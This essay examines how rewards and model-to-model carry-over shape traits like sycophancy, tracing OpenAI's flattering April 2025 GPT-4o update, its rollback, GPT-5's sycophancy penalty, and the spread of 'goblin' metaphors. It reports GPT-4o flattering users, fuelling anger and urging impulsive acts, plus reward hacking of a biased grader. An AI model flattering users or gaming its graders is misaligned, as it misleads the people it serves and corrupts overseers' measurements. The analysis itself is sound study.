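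High strength also doesn't mean all the texts end up alike. A slope of zero could mean they converge on one form or vary so much that their starting points no longer matter. With Llama 3, positivity scores split into two clusters, so a single fixed point describes them badly. The evidence of convergence is stronger for toxicity because the final scores bunch tightly around zero.

Past rewards could have created some of these attractors, since all six models had been through post-training. To check this, Perez and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Post-training moved the attractors for length and difficulty, but hardly moved those for toxicity and positivity. So the base models already tended to drift towards civil text, possibly because developers had removed abusive material from the pre-training data, and post-training seemed to strengthen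 that drift.

### Later experiments with prompting

Later studies often found convergence too, but not always. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that repeatedly paraphrase a text tend to fall into repeating cycles. This held across several models, prompts and text lengths. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated rephrasing or translation sometimes settled on a few sentences and sometimes kept producing new ones. Diversity could rise or fall, depending on the starting sentence and on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words.

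With computer code, a model can be compared with a process that has no learned preferences. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran 150 chains in which a model altered a small program 300 times in succession, and they accepted every valid change. As a control, they used a conventional algorithm that replaces random parts of a program. The algorithm produced about 143 different program structures per chain, whereas the model produced fewer than 20 in 87% of its chains.

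Models visited about 140 structures on average when asked for "exploratory modifications", almost as many as the random algorithm, but only 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation". The number also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed within a single structure in at least one chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited as many as 225. However, a model that keeps returning to the structure it started with may just be copying faithfully. Evidence of attraction requires chains with different starting points to end up in similar places.

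Conversations between models come closer to showing this. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. The debates began in similar ways but ended in a style characteristic of each model, whatever the topic. The same happened when the copies had no side to argue. When different models debated, Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano's style shifted easily.

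The models' conversations ended in different places, which suggests that each model's attractors depend heavily on its own training rather than on one overriding bias shared by all language models. For these models, that training included rewards. The experiments never change the models' weights, so they show what a finished model does to text but not whether training a new model would recreate the same habits.

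### Retraining, with and without selection

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did retrain their models in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They began with 50,000 passages of ordinary text and two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Only text passed from one generation to the next, so every learner started with the same prior, as the theory requires.

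The models increasingly wrote regular forms such as "wringed" for "wrung", though very common irregular forms such as "went" mostly persisted.

Guo and colleagues ran the chain five times and compared the runs using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over the ten generations. Random drift alone would tend to push separate runs apart, so the fall suggests a common attractor. But the runs all began with similar text, and losing rare words may also make samples look more alike.

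A test with a different starting point is more convincing. It measured how systematically a sentence's form followed its meaning. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in chains that began with ordinary text, and from 0.52 to 0.33 in chains that began with artificial, perfectly regular text. Both scores rose slightly before falling.

Two further versions of the experiment discarded 30% of the passages in every generation. One discarded them at random. The other kept the passages that a larger model scored highest on tests of whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they were coherent, and whether their meaning survived summarising. These are the results for Llama 2:

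| | Regularity of English verbs | Match between form and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Generation 10, no filter | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Generation 10, random filter | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Generation 10, quality filter | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Random filtering made almost no difference, because it gave no trait an advantage. With quality filtering, which added selection to the same chain, verbs still became more regular, but by 0.09 instead of 0.25. Selection therefore partly offset the learners' tendency to make verbs regular. The filter did not score verb forms, so it must have favoured irregular verbs indirectly, through other qualities of the passages that contained them.

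Someone who saw only the filtered chain would have found only a modest rise in regularity and might have concluded that the learning bias was weak. Outsiders studying commercial models are in that position, because developers are always rewarding something. Guo and colleagues kept the same filter throughout each run. If they had switched it off halfway, they would have created an artificial change in incentives, and the two-step model predicts that regularity would then have risen faster.

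The paper also estimates how quickly the chains converge, assuming that the change in each generation shrinks exponentially. The estimated rate was about 0.18 without a filter and 0.09 with quality filtering. At these rates, the chains would complete 95% of their change in about 17 and 33 generations respectively. But the rates fit some of the paper's other results poorly. In the unfiltered chain, verb regularity rose by 0.02 in the first generation and was still rising by about 0.023 per generation at the end. A slower rate also doesn't show the direction of selection, because selection can either speed up or slow down convergence in the two-step model. The differences in the table are better evidence than these rates.

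The way text was sampled from the models also explains part of the change. Guo and colleagues normally set the temperature to 0.8, which makes likely words even likelier, and excluded the least likely words. Even a model that copied its training text perfectly would lose rare forms if every generation's text were sampled this way. Verb regularity reached 0.92 at a temperature of 0.5 but still reached 0.81 at a temperature of 1, so temperature probably isn't the whole explanation.

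### How far the results carry over

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B date from 2023 and are very small by current standards. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that larger models need testing, and that it is still unclear when fine-tuning behaves like the random choice in Griffiths and Kalish's theory. Their experiment also measured grammar, which may behave differently from flattery.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied seven traits closer to those that worry companies, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive manner called "bliss". The researchers trained a small model to show a trait, then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous copy's answers. The trait usually held steady or faded. It occasionally grew, but small changes in the set-up could reverse the result. Superstitious optimism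 grew in some runs that began with 24 examples of it, but nearly vanished by the sixth cycle when they used 26.

With enough training examples, bliss persisted for 20 cycles. Griffiths and Kalish's theory would predict this, since each learner copies the previous one more accurately when it has more data. The experiments also provide little evidence that sycophancy grows by itself when models learn from one another, but they don't rule out a learning bias towards it, because they included no test of whether sycophancy returns from zero.

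Companies that reuse old models' text, as OpenAI does, also add fresh human writing, which can make a large difference. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured bias in models that guess people's occupations from their biographies. Over repeated rounds of training, the bias generally grew when the text was model-written but stayed roughly level when it was human-written.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effect of fresh data mathematically. In its setup, people choose their favourites among a model's outputs, and the next model trains on those. If each model trains only on these favourites, the average reward climbs towards the highest level available at the start. The proof assumes a learner that can reproduce its training data exactly, so it describes selection without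 learning bias. Adding real data in every round keeps the model within a limited distance of that data.

Their equation for mixed data has the same form as the two-step model, with the share of real data in place of m and the trait's frequency in that data in place of a. Suppose a tenth of the training text is human-written and half of that tenth shows a trait. Even if the developer removes the trait from all the model-written text, a model that copies its data perfectly will show it 5% of the time. The result would look like regeneration, although the trait came from the human text. For a return-from-zero test, the developer therefore also has to remove the trait from the human text.

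Roe and colleagues also trained models on pairs of responses, teaching them to prefer the latest model's response over the original model's. This effectively rewarded whatever distinguished the two. Superstitious optimism and bliss could grow cycle after cycle, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous weights, but they mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original weights. The experiment did not include sycophancy, but the result suggests that the same reward can have very different effects depending on whether a company updates an existing model or starts again.

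Users' preferences may also change in response to the models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which a model's outputs change what users like, and users' new tastes determine which outputs the next model learns from. In such a loop, w can change gradually without any decision by the company, so no clear date separates the old incentives from the new ones.

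## The flattering GPT-4o update and its withdrawal, 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company called the changes to the model's manner subtle and said the model was "more proactive and better at guiding conversations". Users then shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising them excessively (CNN, 2025). By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later.

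OpenAI published two post-mortems. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The longer one followed on 2 May and is the source of most of the dates above. In it, OpenAI says that besides praising users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The GPT-4o update introduced a reward for flattery, so it provides some evidence about how rewards affect sycophancy. Its withdrawal resembles a second natural experiment, in which that reward was removed, but it provides much less evidence because it involved no training.

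### What changed in training

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

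OpenAI also writes that each change had looked beneficial individually. Some invented numbers show how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a candid one, and user feedback scores it 0.3 higher. If user feedback carries a share k of the total weight, the flattering answer's advantage is

0.3k − 0.2(1 − k) = 0.5k − 0.2

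This is negative until k reaches 0.4. If k starts at zero and two adjustments each add 0.25, flattery has a disadvantage of 0.075 with either adjustment alone but an advantage of 0.05 with both.

A small advantage in reward can make flattering answers much more common. In the usual idealised analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(advantage/β), where β controls how close the trained model must stay to the starting one. If the starting model flatters in 30% of its answers and β is 0.05, the trained model flatters in about 1% with neither adjustment, 9% with one and 54% with both. Someone who tested each adjustment separately for sycophancy would have seen a warning, but OpenAI's launch process didn't include a sycophancy test.

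The two post-mortems describe the role of user ratings slightly differently. The April one presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and says the update went wrong by focusing too much on short-term feedback. The May one describes the ratings as a signal that this update introduced. The day the May post-mortem appeared, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was surprised OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

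The onset would be a cleaner experiment if OpenAI had not already been training on these ratings, because the update would then have created a new incentive rather than strengthened an old one. But even then, users' approval had been influencing GPT-4o in another way. According to the release notes, OpenAI shipped an update in August 2024 that users tended to prefer, while admitting that it couldn't yet specify how the responses differed. Selecting among versions of a model by user preference can favour flattery even if no ratings are used in training.

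### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, has experienced staff talk to the model, checks its safety, and then tries it on a small number of users. OpenAI writes that the April update generally did well on the automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users relying on them emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users seeking harmful help, not ordinary users being flattered.

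Some staff testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive figures and released the update.

The A/B test with real users supported the launch because those who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test was a poor check on the new reward signal, which was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattering people would tend to earn them in the test too.

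The A/B test probably did measure users' immediate reactions correctly. In its April post-mortem, OpenAI blames itself for not fully accounting for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A compliment may please a user at first but irritate them a few days later. It is also possible that most users never minded, and that OpenAI withdrew the update because a minority shared alarming screenshots. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would distinguish these explanations. In either case, what users rewarded that week depended on which users one asked and when.

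### What the rise can tell us

Sycophancy rose in the same update that changed the reward, as the change in reward would predict. This is better evidence that the new reward was responsible than a gradual increase over several years would be, but it is still only moderately good. OpenAI writes that each of the changes "may have played a part", and calls this an early assessment.

The other changes could have raised sycophancy in different ways. Memory gives the model details from earlier conversations, which can change its answers even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Fresher training data could alter the model's default behavior, which in the two-step model means changing m and a at the same time as w.

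OpenAI might be able to separate these causes. It tests adjustments separately, so it may have trained a version with the new reward signal and none of the other changes. Testing that version and the previous GPT-4o for sycophancy would show how much the signal did by itself. Neither post-mortem reports any sycophancy scores, so we know only that the increase was large enough for users to notice within days.

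The remark that the primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check implies that something else was pushing the model towards flattery before April. That could have been a learning bias, which the reward countered much as selection held down the rebuilt trait after the shift in the earlier example. It could equally have been another reward signal that favoured agreeable answers, or flattering examples in the fine-tuning data. Weakening the primary signal would have had the same effect in all three cases.

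### Why the withdrawal tells us less

OpenAI removed the flattery by restoring weights it had trained before the April update, under the earlier mix of rewards. Those weights already flattered less, and the rollback did not involve retraining the updated model under a different reward. The drop in flattery therefore does not show whether the trait would have persisted through such retraining.

An informative experiment would have continued training the flattering model without the ratings signal, kept everything else unchanged, and measured sycophancy at regular intervals. If the reward had been sustaining the trait, sycophancy should have fallen towards its old level. If it had levelled off higher, the cause might have been a learning bias or a leftover reward. Restoring the earlier weights doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it would have had the same immediate effect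 even if no reward could remove sycophancy.

The system-prompt patch on Sunday night is only slightly more useful. OpenAI applied it to the model with the flattering weights, and writes that it was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly. But telling a model not to flatter neither rewards nor trains it, and no one has published a measurement of how well the instruction worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts affect a model's output less than changes in post-training do.

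According to the same document, OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use after the rollback. Even a careful comparison of ChatGPT in mid-April and in May would therefore have mixed the effects of the old weights with those of the new instructions.

Independent evidence about the fix is thin. After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It answered that the idea might be explored in "a philosophical or metaphorical sense", but that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered "Nah". One question to each chatbot, with no answer from before the rollback for comparison, can't show how much ChatGPT had changed.

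Others began building proper tests of sycophancy after the flattering version had been withdrawn. On 30 April, Thacker (2025), in *Introducing the Glazing Score*, announced a benchmark that checks whether models validate irrational beliefs, mirror paranoid thinking and avoid disagreeing with users. In one prompt, a user starts from the idea that plants grow better when people talk to them and asks whether tone matters. Models score well for gently questioning the premise and badly for accepting it. On 8 May, Steven Adler (2025), who had previously led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the rollback had solved the problem. Without a score from the weeks before the update, however, a test in May could measure only how sycophantic ChatGPT was by then.

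Choosing the test would also have been difficult. *Syco-bench*, another independent benchmark, has four parts, which test whether a model sides with the user over a friend, adopts the user's position, prefers ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. Across models, scores on the four parts are only weakly related. A model could improve on one and get worse on another, so no one can check the claim that ChatGPT became less sycophantic without first specifying a test.

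### GPT-5 and a penalty for sycophancy

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and this time it had changed the reward deliberately. According to the system card, OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT traffic, and used that score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), adds that the company trained the model not to agree in examples that would normally lead to over-agreement.

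The system card compares the new models with the most recent GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

OpenAI also randomly sampled responses from early A/B tests with real users. In this sample, sycophancy was 69% less common in the main GPT-5 model than in GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI called these measurements preliminary and gave only the relative change, so the share of ordinary ChatGPT responses that were sycophantic remains unknown.

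OpenAI penalised sycophancy when training GPT-5 and measured it the same way in GPT-4o and GPT-5. Sycophancy fell by nearly two thirds on the fixed test and by slightly more in real conversations. Unlike the April withdrawal, this drop reflects the effect of training. Because the two measurements agree, it is less likely that GPT-5 had merely learned to do well on one set of prompts.

The comparison used the version of GPT-4o in service in the summer, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update that caused the scandal. The fall from 0.145 shows that this later version was still quite sycophantic, at least on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy. Neither document gives a score for the withdrawn version, so we can't tell how far sycophancy fell from its April peak.

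There are other reasons for caution. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its sycophancy reward, and OpenAI has not reported a version of GPT-5 trained without that reward. If the same kind of grader produced both the training scores and the test results, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the forms of sycophancy that the grader detects. Yang and colleagues count only cases in which a model drops a correct answer under pressure, because a model should give up a wrong answer when corrected. OpenAI's single score doesn't show how its test treats that distinction, or how much weight the test gives to such yielding relative to praise.

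The launch announcement treats the score as a share of replies and reports a fall from 14.5% to less than 6%. On that reading, a fall of this size requires little selection pressure in the two-step model. If learners copied the trait perfectly, one round of selection would be enough if each sycophantic reply left about a third as many copies as any other reply. Five rounds would be enough if each sycophantic reply left 80% as many. Reinforcement learning involves many rounds, so even a mild penalty could have caused the fall.

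A trait that a learning bias favors could have fallen just as far. The bias would show in the level at which the trait settled if OpenAI kept penalizing it through further training. GPT-5's score of 5.2% is a single measurement at launch, so sycophancy may have settled there or still been falling.

### The protest and the return of warmth

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it also removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and some users objected strongly. According to Surge AI, a data-labelling company, these users found GPT-4o more personable and engaging, and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts complaints that the new model had forgotten the rapport users had built with the old one and could not follow the private language they had shared with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon announced that paying users could have GPT-4o back.

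OpenAI had partly expected this. Its launch announcement said that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction, although the company believed other improvements had compensated. OpenAI and some users were now rewarding different traits. In April, immediate approval had helped launch a flattering model, and later complaints had helped remove it. In August, complaints helped bring back an older model that had scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement.

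Bringing GPT-4o back again changed which models people used, without any retraining. OpenAI then began adjusting GPT-5 itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company made the model less formal and more likely to use phrases such as "good question" and "great start". OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery, yet calling an ordinary question good is slightly flattering. Either the model used these phrases only when they were deserved, or the tests did not count small compliments.

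OpenAI regards warmth and sycophancy as separable. It launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities, including a supportive one called Listener, and reported that all four met its internal standard for sycophancy. Other research suggests the two are hard to separate. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title states that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase their sycophancy. If this holds for ChatGPT, users who reward warmth will tend to get some flattery too, even if neither they nor OpenAI want it.

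According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, OpenAI promised on 14 October 2025 to release a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. Altman stressed that it would act like a friend only for people who wanted that. When announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from the model's supporters had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These models had updated personalities, and users could choose a "Friendly" style or adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

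While OpenAI was making ChatGPT warmer, it also wrote stricter rules against some of the harms of excessive warmth. On 27 October 2025, according to the release notes, it extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. It also added a section discouraging language that might make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the model.

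Its adjustments to the default models' manner continued into 2026:

| Date | Model | Change announced |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded in tone |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
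| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation |

The January and February updates came 19 days apart and seem to have pushed the model's tone in somewhat different directions. OpenAI attributed the 3 March changes to user feedback. For most of these updates, OpenAI's notes do not specify whether it altered the reward signals, the training examples or only the instructions, and they include no sycophancy figure for any of them. ChatGPT's manner clearly changes within weeks in response to complaints, but it is unknown whether its sycophancy rose with its warmth.

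### Retiring GPT-4o, and the rules of October 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had explained in January that newer models now had the features people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Fortune*, wrote that users were in revolt again, partly because they found the newer model colder.

OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, who had to select it in place of the default, so the 0.1% doesn't measure how few people liked its manner. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people. The figure does show how much defaults matter. Most people use the default model, so a trait can nearly vanish from the answers people receive without users having rejected it.

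Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT did not change any model's weights either, and OpenAI made no changes to its API at that time. As in April 2025, the company moved users from one set of weights to another.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new Model Spec, organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities, in cases they did not fully anticipate. It also warns against the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. This guidance is close to OpenAI's conclusion after the April 2025 update that it had given short-term feedback too much weight.

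However, the new rules may not all push in the same direction. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, which should now depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the changes. Some users prefer to hear that they are right. A model could follow their taste in tone while remaining honest about the facts, but a reward signal based on how much they like the answer may also favor agreeing with them about the facts.

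The April update showed that OpenAI's models don't always follow its rules. In a passage that KIberblick quotes, the company writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that the later GPT-5 models it tested score in the mid-to-high 80s overall for compliance with its rules, with improvements in honesty among other areas. In earlier generations, reasoning models complied distinctly more than other models, but that difference has largely gone. OpenAI cautions that some increase was to be expected, because the rules have changed since it trained the older models. The overall score also combines sycophancy with many other kinds of behaviour, so it can rise while sycophancy stays the same.

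### Sycophancy without a reward either way

Twice in these 18 months, OpenAI changed the reward in training and described the result, and both times sycophancy moved in the direction of the reward. It rose in April 2025, when users' ratings gained influence, and fell in GPT-5, when OpenAI penalised it. Each change appeared within a single release. These results show that sycophancy is not fixed, and make it implausible that training produces the same amount of it whatever the company rewards.

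The episode doesn't show how much sycophancy training would produce if nothing rewarded or penalised it, which is the frequency a in the two-step model. In that model, a trait settles above a when rewarded and below a when penalised, so measurements taken after it had settled under each would give upper and lower bounds on a. The April version could have provided the upper bound, but OpenAI published no score for it. GPT-5's score of 5.2% could provide the lower bound, but only if sycophancy had stopped falling by then. Even then, we would know only that a is above 5.2% on OpenAI's test, which is compatible with either a weak or a very strong learning bias.

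GPT-4o's 14.5% doesn't fill the gap. The model was trained with a primary reward signal that discouraged sycophancy and probably with others that encouraged it, and outsiders don't know which were stronger.

OpenAI could come much closer to an answer by repeating GPT-5's post-training without the sycophancy score or any signal based on users' approval, and then running the same test. It would also have to check that the remaining signals, such as helpfulness, did not favor agreeable answers, and exclude older models' responses from the fine-tuning examples to rule out carry-over from those models.

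## The spread of "goblin" in OpenAI's models, 2025–2026

From late 2025, ChatGPT used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more and more often in its metaphors. The habit did far less harm than flattery, but OpenAI learned much more about its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, identifies a reward signal that favoured these words and reports that they also appeared in text used to train a later model. The case is therefore a rare example of how a reward and carry-over from one model to the next can combine.

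### Tracing the word to a reward

OpenAI first investigated its models' use of "goblin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. It gives no absolute rates, so both words may still have been very rare.

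These percentages don't show that training favoured the words. ChatGPT users can choose a personality, a ready-made system prompt that sets the model's manner. There were eight by then, as the OpenAI executive Simo writes in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, and GPT-5.1 was better at following users' own instructions throughout a conversation. If more people had chosen a playful personality, or the model had stayed in it for longer, "goblin" could have become more common for that reason alone.

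A larger rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared the personalities. One of them, "Nerdy", told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio between the two rates was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

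An average Nerdy response thus had about 78 times as many goblins as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

The wording of the prompt probably explains only a small part of this. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news story about the report, gives figures from an OpenAI chart that compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
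| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate of "goblin" rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, which multiplies it by about 40, and by 64% under Default, which multiplies it by 1.64. If the 78-fold ratio describes GPT-5.4, and use outside Nerdy grew as it did under Default, then Nerdy responses had only about three times as many goblins as other responses under GPT-5.2 (78 × 1.64 / 40). In that case, unless OpenAI rewrote the Nerdy prompt between the two models, something in training must have caused most of the difference between Nerdy and other responses in GPT-5.4.

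OpenAI examined responses that its models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the scores of responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those without. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Comparing scores this way amounts to measuring the selection term in the Price equation.

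The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, and doesn't show how much higher the scores were or whether the word itself raised them. The signal was meant to reward playful writing, and playful responses may contain "goblin" more often. In that case, the word spread because it appeared in responses that were rewarded for being playful. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same responses again. The result would matter for the remedy, because a reward for playfulness could favour another creature after "goblin" was removed.

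A controlled experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the idea that a grader's bias toward certain words can change what a model writes. Researchers trained models on scores from a grader with such a bias. After a certain point in training, the biased score kept rising while an unbiased score levelled off or fell. In two settings with other biases, the models never learned to exploit them, and the researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was too rare for training to find quickly.

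If that is right, ChatGPT must have mentioned goblins occasionally before the reward made such mentions more common. One guess about why comes from a commenter in the online discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, who noted that engineers already speak of "gremlins in the machine" and suggested that models favour such metaphors because a single word conveys a lot of hidden complexity. That would be a learning bias, since models would use the metaphor more often than their training text does. But the bias could be very weak, because a few mentions would have been enough for the reward to reinforce, and ordinary copying from engineers' writing could have produced those.

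### How it spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond those responses, it tracked how often the two words appeared with and without the prompt during training. OpenAI reports that mentions without the prompt rose by "nearly the same relative proportion" as mentions with it.

The word can spread beyond the Nerdy prompt because training that makes it more likely there adjusts weights the model uses under every prompt. A reward that applies only to Nerdy responses does nothing to discourage the word in others. The spread can be hard to notice. Suppose "goblin" appears in 1% of Nerdy responses and in one of every 5,000 others. If both rates rise fivefold, it appears in 5% of Nerdy responses but only one of every 1,000 others.

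The figures from ordinary use don't fit neatly with equal relative growth. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of "goblin" grew about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality but by less than two thirds under Default. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. The tasks used in training may have differed from ordinary conversations, or later training may have reduced use of the word under some prompts but not others.

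The growth in ordinary use was also larger for personalities that sound closer to Nerdy, such as Quirky, and mentions fell under the two businesslike personalities. So the habit seems to have spread mainly to prompts that called for a similar style. The evidence that it spread at all is fairly good, because OpenAI saw both rates rise together during training. It is less clear how much of the 64% rise under Default came from the Nerdy reward, since GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2 in many other ways. OpenAI could find out by training a copy of GPT-5.4 without that reward, but it doesn't report having done so.

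### What retiring Nerdy changed

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, soon after launching GPT-5.4. Mentions of the two words then dropped steeply in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model's reasoning version. In a caption in its report, OpenAI attributes the drop to the withdrawal.

A drop of that kind could occur without any change in the model. Of every 1,000 mentions of "goblin" before the withdrawal, 667 came from Nerdy responses. If former Nerdy users kept asking as many questions but saw the word only as often as everyone else, the same number of responses would contain about 342 mentions, a fall of 66% from a composition effect alone.

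The actual effect could be smaller, because people who chose Nerdy may also prompt ChatGPT in other ways that lead it to use the word. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post about the habit, had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and told it that the goblins were welcome. Goblins and tiny hats then appeared every other turn. Former Nerdy users could easily have written similar instructions.

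The fall in GPT-5.4 is therefore weak evidence that the trait itself responded to a change in incentives. It followed from moving users from one system prompt to another, much as the withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o moved users to other models. A better test would compare the rate of "goblin" under the Default personality before and after mid-March. If withdrawing the Nerdy personality only changed the mix of responses, that rate should have stayed level, apart from any effect of former Nerdy users arriving. A fall would suggest that OpenAI had also changed something else.

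### From trial responses to training data

OpenAI believes that the reward also had a longer-lasting effect, through the text its models wrote during training. The Nerdy reward favours playful responses, some of which happen to contain a creature word. Reinforcement learning makes such responses more likely, so the word appears in more of the model's later trial responses, known as *rollouts*. OpenAI then reuses some rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on them uses the word more often, so the next round of reinforcement learning has more responses containing it to reward.

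The two-step model shows when such a loop would grow. For a rare trait, it simplifies to

p′ ≈ (1 − m)wp

where m is now the share of fine-tuning examples that don't come from old models, assuming that those examples contain practically no goblins. Suppose half of the examples are old rollouts and the reward triples the use of the word. Each generation then has one and a half times as many goblins as the last. If OpenAI removes the reward but keeps reusing rollouts, the number instead halves each time, so a word found in 4% of responses would still be in 0.5% after three generations. Carry-over can thus keep a habit visible for several releases with no reward and no learning bias, although it gradually fades.

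### GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the two words more than GPT-5.4 did. Losing the Nerdy responses should have reduced the count, so that personality can't explain the rise. Arena, a company that lets the public compare models, also saw the increase in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's statement that its site had no instruction against gremlins.

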